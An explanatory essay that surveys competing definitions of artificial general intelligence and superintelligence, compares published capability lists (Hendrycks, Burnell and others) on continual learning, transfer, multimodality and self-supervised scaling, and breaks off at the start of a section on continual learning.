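# Defining AGI and superintelligence by required abilities: continual learning, transfer, multimodality and self-supervised scaling

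## What AGI and ASI mean, and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) means an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. These definitions are loose, and people who work on AI disagree about how to make them more precise.

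Much depends on how AGI is defined. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that AGI is a goal for companies, a prediction about where the technology is heading, and, for some researchers, the point at which extreme risks begin. Yet when Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

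Many authors try to define the term with a capability list, which names the abilities a system must have. These lists differ, partly because the people who first used the term wanted it for different purposes.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between armed states, and he worried about military production that could run without people. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples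 were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Gubrud cared about whether such systems could replace people in this work. They could copy the brain but did not have to, and they did not have to be conscious.

Quotations of Gubrud's definition tend to omit the words "industrial or military". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes it without them, which widens the definition to cover any operation.

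Computer scientists arrived at the term independently of Gubrud. In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, as he recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years later.

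The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival name, "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed rude to the people who had built them, and because it already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle had used it to name the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and the term "AGI" does not imply that thesis or its denial.

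In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) give what they call a loose definition of AGI: a system that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. They contrast this with narrow AI, which they say made up most of the field at the time. They also reject the phrase "human-level intelligence". They argue that the human level is hard to specify because people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and that it is even harder to specify for a machine that does not work like a person.

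A machine that ran a factory could meet Gubrud's definition without any self-understanding, which Goertzel and Pennachin require. Their definition sets no human standard, so a machine could meet it without matching a human worker at anything. Goertzel has since conceded that the word "general" is awkward, because every real system will have limits and will handle some problems better than others. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a definition has to specify how much is enough.

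### Shanahan's definition and the OpenAI Charter

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, defined AGI by its ability to learn. In his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, as Morris and colleagues quote it, AGI is an AI with no fixed speciality that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Under this definition, the system need not know how to do any of those tasks when it is first switched on. The definition also doesn't specify how well the system must perform a task to count as having learned it.

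OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires better performance than people's but doesn't mention learning, although it is hard to see how a system could do many jobs for long without learning.

Morris and colleagues see merit in the Charter's wording because it leaves open how the system works inside and because economic value provides at least a rough measure. But they object that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price, though they may show up indirectly in the sale of a novel or the career of a chief executive. They also object that economic value seems to require deployment. If law or custom kept a system out of every accounting office, then on a strict reading of the Charter it would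 not be AGI, even if it were technically able to do an accountant's job. Morris and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system *could* do the work. That reading seems better for judging the system itself, since a change in the licensing rules for accountants does not make a machine more or less intelligent.

Other words in the Charter are ambiguous too. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and these give different results. "Humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. OpenAI's more recent statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

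### Learning or doing, and over what range

Each of these definitions depends on two choices, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use as the axes of a map in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One axis runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks, divided into four scopes: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The four definitions above differ on both axes and in the level of performance they require.

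| Definition | Do or learn? | Over what range? | How well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Do, with the ability to acquire knowledge | Industrial and military operations that need a human mind | Well enough to replace the human |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Both | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | Not stated |
| Shanahan, 2015 | Learn | As broad as a human's | Not stated |
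| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Do | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans |

AGI can be defined by what a system can already do or by what it can learn to do. Suppose one system can draft contracts, translate Finnish and repair software, but can't learn anything new. Another starts out knowing almost nothing, but masters each of those jobs after a week of instruction. The first could qualify under a definition based on existing skills, and the second under one based on learning. Each seems deficient by the other's standard, because the fixed system will fall behind as soon as the work changes and the learner is of no use until somebody has taught it.

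Goldfeder and colleagues favor defining AGI by learning rather than doing, partly because of how each would be measured. They argue that a definition based on doing requires testing the system on an ever-growing set of tasks, while one based on learning lets the evaluator measure how fast the system adapts to a new task. This is a fair point, but someone still has to choose which new tasks to time and make sure they are new to a system whose training may have included a large share of everything ever published. In practice, many authors don't choose between the two definitions. Morris and colleagues, for instance, define AGI by performance but include learning new skills among the tasks on which the system has to perform.

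The range of tasks a system must handle is hard to settle. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system can do everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. The obvious alternative is to require what humans can do, but that phrase has two meanings, which they say other researchers confuse. It can mean the wide set of things an average educated adult can do, such as planning, moving about, thinking abstractly and making sense of a scene. Or it can mean everything humanity can do through specialisation, with one person becoming a surgeon and another a plumber. A system that matched only a typical adult could not remove an appendix, while one that matched every specialist would be more capable than any individual person.

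Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans are general in either sense. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history but loses easily to an ordinary computer program. They say we call him good at chess only because the rest of us are so bad at it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that matters, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

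They may well be right, but their point counts mostly against the word "general". A judge can still set the human range as the target without believing that it contains every possible task, much as a driving examiner uses the local road network. But the judge has to specify whose range it is.

### Breadth and level of performance

How many things a system can do and how well it does them are separate questions. A pocket calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic and is useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs trained on great quantities of text to produce more of it, could turn to almost any subject and were not much good at most of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses this pair to show that the level of intelligence is a second dimension, independent of generality. (Morris and colleagues would not count the calculator as AI in the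 first place. For a system that is superhuman and narrow they give the chess engine Stockfish.)

Researchers have long disagreed about how much weight a definition of AGI should give to breadth and to performance. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could discuss a wide range of topics and do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, "general" means broad, and quality can come later. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is crucial but also require performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet have that ability by their standard. In September 2023, they judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple programming but below that standard at most other tasks, including mathematics. They called such systems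 "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for general systems on a scale that ends in superintelligence.

Both positions are coherent, so two informed people in 2023 could agree on everything a chatbot did and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call ASI, so they don't count a system as general unless it is superhuman. Goertzel and the other early researchers expected AGI to become ASI in time, but they kept the two concepts separate, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

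Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an executive order of September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". In US government documents from after that date, the word may therefore refer to any AI system, whatever its abilities. Here the word keeps its technical meaning.

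### Four requirements that keep coming up

Authors who draw up capability lists, or argue over them, return again and again to continual learning, transfer, multimodality and self-supervised scaling.

Continual learning is acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills after deployment, once the developer has trained and released a system. For example, a new shop assistant who learns the returns policy in January still knows it in March and hasn't forgotten how to work the till. Continual learning differs from in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its current input without changing its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Once that information is no longer in the input, the model loses what it learned from it.

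Transfer means using what was learned on one task to learn another faster or do it better. Someone who speaks Spanish will usually pick up Italian sooner than someone who speaks only English, because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar.

Multimodality is the ability to take in, combine or produce several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Someone cooking from a video, for example, hears the quantities, sees how brown the onions should be, and reads the tin to check that the tomatoes are the right ones.

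Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data by having it predict one part of the data from another. It is like covering a word in a newspaper, guessing it, and then checking the page. The data supplies the answers, so nobody has to write them. Language models train this way by predicting the next word, and as Musser explains, doing that well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

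Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. In the newspaper exercise, this would mean giving the reader a larger memory, a taller stack of newspapers and many more hours of guessing. "Self-supervised scaling" combines self-supervised learning with scaling, and it is how developers built large language models.

Continual learning, transfer and multimodality are abilities that an evaluator can test, for example by teaching a system a new procedure and checking days later whether it still remembers it, or by asking it what a chart shows. Self-supervised scaling is a way of building a system, which behavioural tests can't detect directly. If two systems gave the same answers to every question, a capability test would score them the same, even if only one had been trained by large-scale text prediction.

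Most of the researchers above think a definition should cover only abilities. The first principle in Morris and colleagues' paper is that AGI is about capabilities, not processes, and Burnell and colleagues likewise describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. Gubrud said much the same in 1997 when he wrote that AGI need not copy the brain, although Morris and colleagues observe that his phrase about rivalling the brain's "complexity and speed" still refers to the machinery. Even Goldfeder and colleagues, who recommend self-supervised learning as a promising way to acquire generic knowledge, do not include it in their definition of the goal.

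### The decisions a judge has to make

Judging whether a particular system is AGI requires seven decisions. Their order matters because each depends on the ones before it, and because a judge who makes the early ones after seeing the scores can reach almost any verdict.

1. Choose the definition. This fixes whether the system must already do the tasks or be able to learn them, over what range, and whether breadth alone is enough.

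2. Turn the definition into a list of abilities. Burnell and colleagues name ten, among them perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. An ability that is missing from the list cannot count against the system, however badly the system lacks it.

3. Pick tests for each ability. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate one ability at a time, that the system has not met in training, and that an independent party has checked. They also want variety in difficulty and format, since a quirk in the way a task is set can push scores up or down.

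4. Decide on the human baseline, meaning the group of people, and the point in their range of scores, with which to compare the system. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so that its written English competes with that of fluent, literate people. The same essay could beat the middle of one group and fall short of the middle of the other.

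5. Draw the system boundary, which determines what is sitting the test: the model alone, or the model with its tools, its memory and its harness, the software through which it receives a task, keeps its state and acts. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since that is what people use. They admit the price, which is that a model then seems to gain intelligence when somebody writes better software around it, rather as if a person grew cleverer on being handed a calculator.

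6. Adopt a scoring rule for combining the results. Take a system that outscores 60 per cent of people on nine abilities and 20 per cent on learning. Its average is 56, comfortably in the upper half. Under a rule that every ability must reach the halfway mark, it fails.

7. Set the threshold. Burnell and colleagues describe one hypothetical system that scores above the human median on all ten of their abilities and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. The first can match at least half of the people in the sample and the second almost any of them, and somebody has to say which of the two, if either, deserves the name.

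## Choosing a list: what the main definitions require

The choice of abilities partly determines whether a system counts as generally intelligent, before anyone tests it. Two published lists of these abilities are detailed enough to test a system against. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on a psychological theory of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew theirs, published in March 2026, from several sciences of the mind. Both lists have ten headings, but most of the headings differ.

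### A list built on intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", by which they mean breadth and depth. They turn this definition into a list of abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, is among the paper's 33 authors.

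CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining why scores on different tests are correlated. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on reading comprehension, so the analyst supposes that both tests partly reflect one unobserved ability, called a factor. In the simplest model, a person's standardised score on a test is z = λF + e, where F is the person's standing on the factor, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the test reflects that factor, and e is everything peculiar to the test. If the model is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a reading test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If two puzzles about rotating shapes correlate much more strongly than their loadings predict, one factor is not enough, and the analyst adds another for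 whatever the puzzles share.

Charles Spearman proposed a single factor in 1904 and called it g, for general intelligence. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) recount that later psychologists doubted one number was enough, because a person can be much better in one domain than in another, and two people with the same overall level can have quite different strengths.

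CHC theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as induction or associative memory, account for the correlations within small groups of similar tests. Narrow abilities also correlate with one another, so analysts can use those correlations to find broad abilities, and then look for a general factor above those. Psychologists have been doing this for more than a century, revising their classification of abilities as new tests came in.

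According to Hendrycks and colleagues, by the 2000s the publishers of almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests had revised them to reflect CHC theory, whether or not they said so. Anyone testing an AI can therefore use existing tests for most of the abilities. But a recent test's fit with the theory is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the test's designers may have been aiming for that fit. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and they refer readers to a 2019 article by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom for the challenges to it.

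They derive ten broad abilities from this theory, adapt them for machines and give each 10 points out of 100. Each broad ability contains narrow ones with their own points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Broad ability (10 points each) | Narrow abilities, with their points | A sample task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
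| Reading and writing | Comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3, letters and words 1 | Find the warranty period in a document |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Work out how many pens someone has after several purchases |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Fit three cities and the available flights into a 14-day trip |
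| Working memory | Visual 4, textual 2, auditory 2, cross-modal 2 | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | Name a person met yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List as many uses for a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | Find the way to the centre of a maze |
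| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetic coding 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme |
| Speed | Ten abilities at 1 each, including reading speed, reaction time and pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. On the paper's website, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the ten abilities into four groups: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output.

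Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth rather than deriving them from factor analysis, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The smaller point values are also choices. For example, planning, which any long piece of work depends on, is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

"A Definition of AGI" scores working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval separately, which makes it harder for a strength in one to hide a weakness in another. It calls the workarounds that hide such weaknesses "capability contortions". For example, a model that can fit a whole codebase in its input can seem to remember it, but will need the same input again tomorrow. Similarly, a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up on the web.

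The standard is one person's abilities rather than everyone's combined skills, so the list leaves out skills such as appendix surgery. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 points describes someone highly proficient in every area tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. As a result, two evaluators may give the same system different scores.

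### A list built from several sciences

Burnell and colleagues searched psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science for the processes that seem to matter for intelligent behaviour, rather than starting from a single theory or statistical method. They drew on experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can show that two abilities are separate even when healthy people who are good at one are usually good at the other. A 1980 study they cite found that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a pattern-analysing skill, which is a reason to list learning a skill separately from learning a fact.

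Choosing the headings was still a matter of judgement. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and hypothesize that these ten faculties cover what a highly general and capable system needs. They reason that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them would probably fail at some real-world task that most people can do. They say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

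Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks. Perception covers taking in information, such as detecting the edge of an object, and generation covers producing output, such as speaking a sentence. Attention includes ignoring distractions and noticing unexpected events. The six kinds of learning include learning by watching others, by practice, and from reward and punishment. Memory covers facts, events, skills and remembering to do something later. It also includes forgetting, because keeping outdated information makes it harder to retrieve what is needed.

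The other basic faculties have more to do with controlling thought. Reasoning includes deduction, induction, analogy, mathematical reasoning and abduction (inferring the most likely explanation for an observation). Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as judging how likely one's answer is to be right. Executive functions, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks, keep behaviour directed at a goal.

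Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which need several of the basic ones to work together. Under social cognition, Burnell and colleagues list cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and note that the last two could be harmful. The taxonomy covers only what a system can do, so an honest system could still have the ability to deceive. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to study separately what a system tends to do, including how well its values match people's.

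### Comparing the two lists item by item

Hardly any heading covers the same abilities in both lists. On-the-spot reasoning in the Hendrycks list corresponds to parts of four DeepMind faculties: reasoning, executive functions, social cognition and problem solving. Reading and writing are a single ability in the Hendrycks list but are divided between perception and generation in the DeepMind list. Working memory has its own heading in the Hendrycks list. The DeepMind list puts it under executive functions because manipulating information in one's head takes attention and sometimes reasoning as well as memory.

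Where a definition places knowledge could change how a model is judged. Hendrycks and colleagues separate general knowledge from the storage of new memories, so a model that knows many facts but retains nothing from the day before scores well on the first and zero on the second. Burnell and colleagues put world knowledge under memory, together with memory for events. If an evaluator averaged the memory tests, the same model could still get a respectable memory score. Its weakness should show up under learning, but Burnell and colleagues say that learning and memory are hard to separate in testing.

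Speed is worth 10 points in the Hendrycks list. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, though they want evaluators to measure it throughout. A system that matched a well-educated adult at everything but took an hour over each answer could score no more than 90 on the Hendrycks list, so it would not be AGI. Its DeepMind profile could still be flawless, with its slowness recorded separately.

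Only the DeepMind list has separate headings for metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, but Hendrycks and colleagues cover parts of them. They mention attention in defining both reasoning and working memory. They test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists often use to assess executive functions. In this test, a player has to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". For social ability, they count empathy as part of common sense and recognising emotion in faces as part of captioning images, and they give two more points for theory of mind.

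Metacognition gets the least coverage. The closest item is avoiding hallucinations, worth four points. A model that rarely made mistakes and was equally certain of every answer could earn most of those points, but it would do badly on the DeepMind test of whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

Neither list has a heading for creativity. Burnell and colleagues explain that people disagree about how to define it and that judging the quality of a new thing is subjective. Their list does cover some of what creativity draws on, such as flexible thinking and knowledge of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to measuring creativity than their headings suggest, because they give six points to fluency in producing ideas, words and sketches. One task, listing uses for a pencil, is much like a standard creativity test. But it rewards having many ideas, and a person can do well on it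 without being able to come up with a good idea for a novel.

The lists differ on physical action. Apart from the one point for using a pointer, Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They include questions about movement, such as which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but the system only has to choose the path. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot under generation, alongside computer control and tool use. They do not say whether a system with no body fails that item or skips it, so an evaluator has to decide.

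Hendrycks and colleagues give three points for generating images and short videos, although few well-educated adults can produce a video of someone typing without filming it. Burnell and colleagues classify direct image generation as something machines can do and people can't, and leave it for a later version of their taxonomy. Leaving it out seems more consistent with using people as the standard.

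Burnell and colleagues say that earlier proposals, including the Hendrycks list, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Both criticisms of the Hendrycks list are fair, since it treats metacognition and social ability thinly and comes without a human sample, though their own list has no separate entry for musical judgement. Their list was also further from being usable. In March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, whereas a patient person could already work through the Hendrycks tasks by hand.

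### Shorter lists and other traditions

AI researchers who wanted to build general systems had made their own list before either of these. Adams and 11 colleagues, including Ben Goertzel, developed it around a 2009 workshop in Tennessee and named 14 areas of competence. Some are familiar, such as memory, reasoning and planning, but others, such as motivation, emotion and physical action, have no heading in the two lists above. Building and creation also had a heading, which included forming new concepts and verbal invention. Perception included smell and taste, and motivation included altruism and the ability to put off a reward.

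They were trying to help researchers think of good tests, and they worried that people would otherwise design only tasks that suited their own test environment. A long and untidy list is useful for that purpose. They said that science could not yet supply a precise list, and that they were not advocating any particular one.

The same group also adapted a set of design requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray. The system has to learn incrementally while it operates and take on new tasks without reprogramming. It also has to "realize a symbol system", which concerns its internal workings. A neural network that met every other requirement might fail this one if nobody could find symbols in it. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues have such a requirement.

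Goertzel's descriptions of AGI put generalisation first. In the introduction to a volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel say AGI includes the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2023) quotes what Goertzel called the core AGI hypothesis, that an intelligence with broad scope and strong generalisation is "qualitatively different" from a narrower one. If that is right, adding narrow skills will not produce AGI, however many are added. Goertzel also expects an AGI to keep learning whether or not anyone is using it. In TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, he argued that reaching AGI would take new ways to ground knowledge and learn continually, and that scaling existing methods would not be enough.

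Seth Herd, who spent more than two decades studying how the brain performs complex cognition, derives a short list of abilities from the idea of full generality. His essay *Real AGI* describes "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". He argues that people can think about anything with some success, including their own thinking, so a general system has to be able to reflect. Reflection lets it organise its steps of thought, which is reasoning. It has to learn as it goes to think about subjects that were not in its training data, and it almost has to act on its own to find the information it needs. Herd concludes that something with all these traits would be a coherent entity with goals.

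The step to autonomy is the weakest, as Herd acknowledges by writing "almost". A system could ask a person to fetch the information and still think about any subject. But Herd is concerned about systems that might be dangerous, and a system that pursues its own subgoals is more worrying than one that waits for instructions. That concern helps explain why his list includes autonomy but not musical judgement.

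In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) require an AGI to learn throughout its life, mostly without human supervision, in real time and with limited resources. Their companion paper, *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), adds generalising, forming analogies and unlearning old knowledge. Unlearning is close to the forgetting that Burnell and colleagues ask for. Voss and Jovanović also require a system to represent knowledge as concepts with measurable attributes, and recommend storing it in a fast, integrated knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Voss's company, Aigo.ai, builds systems around such a graph.

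The requirements may still be right, but this is a reason to check whether each one describes an ability or the author's own design. The same caution applies to the test that Voss and Jovanović ran in August 2023. They gave three systems 419 simple statements and then asked 737 questions about them. Aigo's system answered 88.89 per cent correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35.33 per cent, and GPT-4, in a version that could take in only 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, scored under 1 per cent. Voss and Jovanović devised and graded this test themselves, although they recommend that an outside party develop benchmarks.

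Several lists from 2026 are based on what current systems lack. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the weaknesses of AI systems and sorted them under five headings. They want systems that keep a persistent internal state, pursue goals autonomously, monitor themselves, interact with an environment, and learn and adapt. Mathematics and general knowledge have no heading, presumably because current systems are already good at them. Leaving them out makes sense for a research agenda but would be odd in a definition, since a system could have all five qualities and still be unable to do basic arithmetic.

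Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, says that any bridge from narrow AI to AGI must cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without a person retuning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. Kriuk credits scaling with great success at the first, partial success at the second and almost none at the third, because a large language model facing a problem that suits a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no tests) "does not become a decision tree". That is accurate, but a person does not become a decision tree either, and can still write one down and follow it. Kriuk also counts writing a prompt as human tuning, a standard that would also apply to a manager explaining a job to a new employee.

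Other definitions count more than the model as part of the system. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says general capability emerges from models, tools, memory and human oversight working together. It lists three qualities: coherent action over long periods, transfer of competence between domains with limited retraining, and safe, accountable operation. Safety is a sensible requirement for a system that institutions depend on, but it is a different question from intelligence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes "Physical AGI" by its breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity. It emphasizes carrying skills into conditions the system was not prepared for, and acting in the world in order to learn.

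Goldfeder and colleagues object to checklists of any kind and would instead measure how fast a system learns. They would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do.

### The four requirements in each list

The table marks whether each list requires continual learning, transfer, multimodality and self-supervised scaling. "Implied" means that another requirement appears to depend on the ability, and "optional" means that the authors mention the ability but would accept a system that lacks some or all of it.

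| List | Continual learning | Transfer | Multimodality | Self-supervised scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Required: "incremental, online learning" | Implied: new tasks need no "re-programming" | Implied: perception includes "cross-modal" | Absent: the design rule is a "symbol system" |
| Goertzel, in Wang and Goertzel and TechRadar | Required: must "enable continual learning" | Required: "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas" | Absent: must "ground knowledge", but he names no senses | Absent: not by "simply scaling current approaches" |
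| Voss and Jovanović | Required: "life-long" learning | Implied: must "adjust to new situations and environments" | Required: must learn "images and movement" | Optional: "unsupervised or self-supervised", without "massive amounts" of data |
| Herd, in *Real AGI* | Required: "continuous learning from ongoing experience" | Implied: can "think about anything with some success" | Absent: no sense among the traits | Absent: no training method among the traits |
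| Hendrycks and colleagues | Required: "continually learn new information" | Implied: must "solve novel" problems | Required: "text, visual, auditory" | Absent: points are for tasks only |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Implied: must "acquire new skills", with no mention of keeping them | Implied: must "learn generic knowledge" | Implied: "diversity of models and modalities" | Optional: self-supervision is "a potential pathway" |
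| Burnell and colleagues | Required: "learn (and retain) new knowledge and skills" | Implied: forming concepts is "important for generalization" | Optional: "may not need to perceive all modalities" | Absent: no "specific modeling approaches" |
| *Pathways to AGI* | Absent: action "over long horizons", but not learning | Required: "transfers competence across domains" | Absent: no sense among the three qualities | Absent: no training method among the three qualities |
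| Akinrele and colleagues | Required: "learning and adaptation" | Implied: "adapt across a broad range of tasks" | Absent: "environment interaction" specifies no senses | Absent: they fault reliance on "static training data" |
| *Physical AI* | Required: "acquire knowledge for later tasks" | Required: skills carry "beyond the conditions covered by its preparation" | Implied: ties knowledge to "intervention" | Absent: no training method among the four dimensions |

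Eight of the ten lists require continual learning. This agreement means more because the authors reached it in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues started from tests of human memory, Herd from the idea of generality, and Akinrele and colleagues from the failures of existing systems. But they do not all mean the same thing by continual learning. Herd counts working memory as one of four kinds of continuous learning and compares it to the text in a language model's current input. By the definition used here, that is in-context learning, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues score it separately from storage.

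All ten lists require or imply transfer, but the two most detailed ones give it no heading of its own, probably because they draw on psychology. Psychologists usually measure an ability by scoring people on a test, and a single score cannot show whether learning one task makes another easier. On-the-spot reasoning is a poor substitute for transfer, because Hendrycks and colleagues define it by problems that people cannot solve from learned habits alone. Goertzel and the engineers came to the subject from programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. They thought this failure to transfer was what made AI narrow.

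Multimodality divides the lists more evenly, largely according to how closely each one is modeled on humans. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and their list includes sight, hearing and the human division between short-term and long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues also compare machines with people, but they expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, so they leave the choice of senses open and avoid assuming that a machine's memory has the same parts as ours. Herd takes from people only the ability to think about anything, which does not obviously require sight.

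The choice of psychological theory also affects which abilities are listed. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which Adams and colleagues also describe, has eight forms of intelligence, including bodily-kinaesthetic and interpersonal. If Hendrycks and colleagues had started from Gardner's theory instead of CHC, bodily skill and dealing with other people might each have had a heading, and speed might not have had one.

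None of the ten lists requires self-supervised scaling. Voss and Jovanović come closest. They would have a system learn mostly in two ways, one of which is self-supervision, but they prefer a carefully designed curriculum to huge amounts of text.

The DeepMind headings are the better starting point for judging whether a system matches a person, because a serious weakness in metacognition or social ability is harder to miss when each has its own score. The evaluator should follow Hendrycks and colleagues in reporting what a system knows separately from what it can newly remember. Speed should also be recorded alongside the profile. Either list also needs a separate test of transfer, in which the system learns one task and the evaluator measures how much that helps with another.

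## Testing for continual learning

Eight of the ten lists require continual learning, but most deployed language models cannot do it by themselves. Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged from its release until the next version. Anything a user teaches the model in the meantime has to be stored outside the weights, and people disagree about whether that counts as learning.

### Why developers freeze the weights

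Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, argues that this is for the best. If every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Updates are also expensive, because they need training equipment and each one should be followed by a new round of safety tests (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, *Learning on the Job*, 2026). Some companies still update their models often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained its Composer model on customer usage data as often as every five hours.

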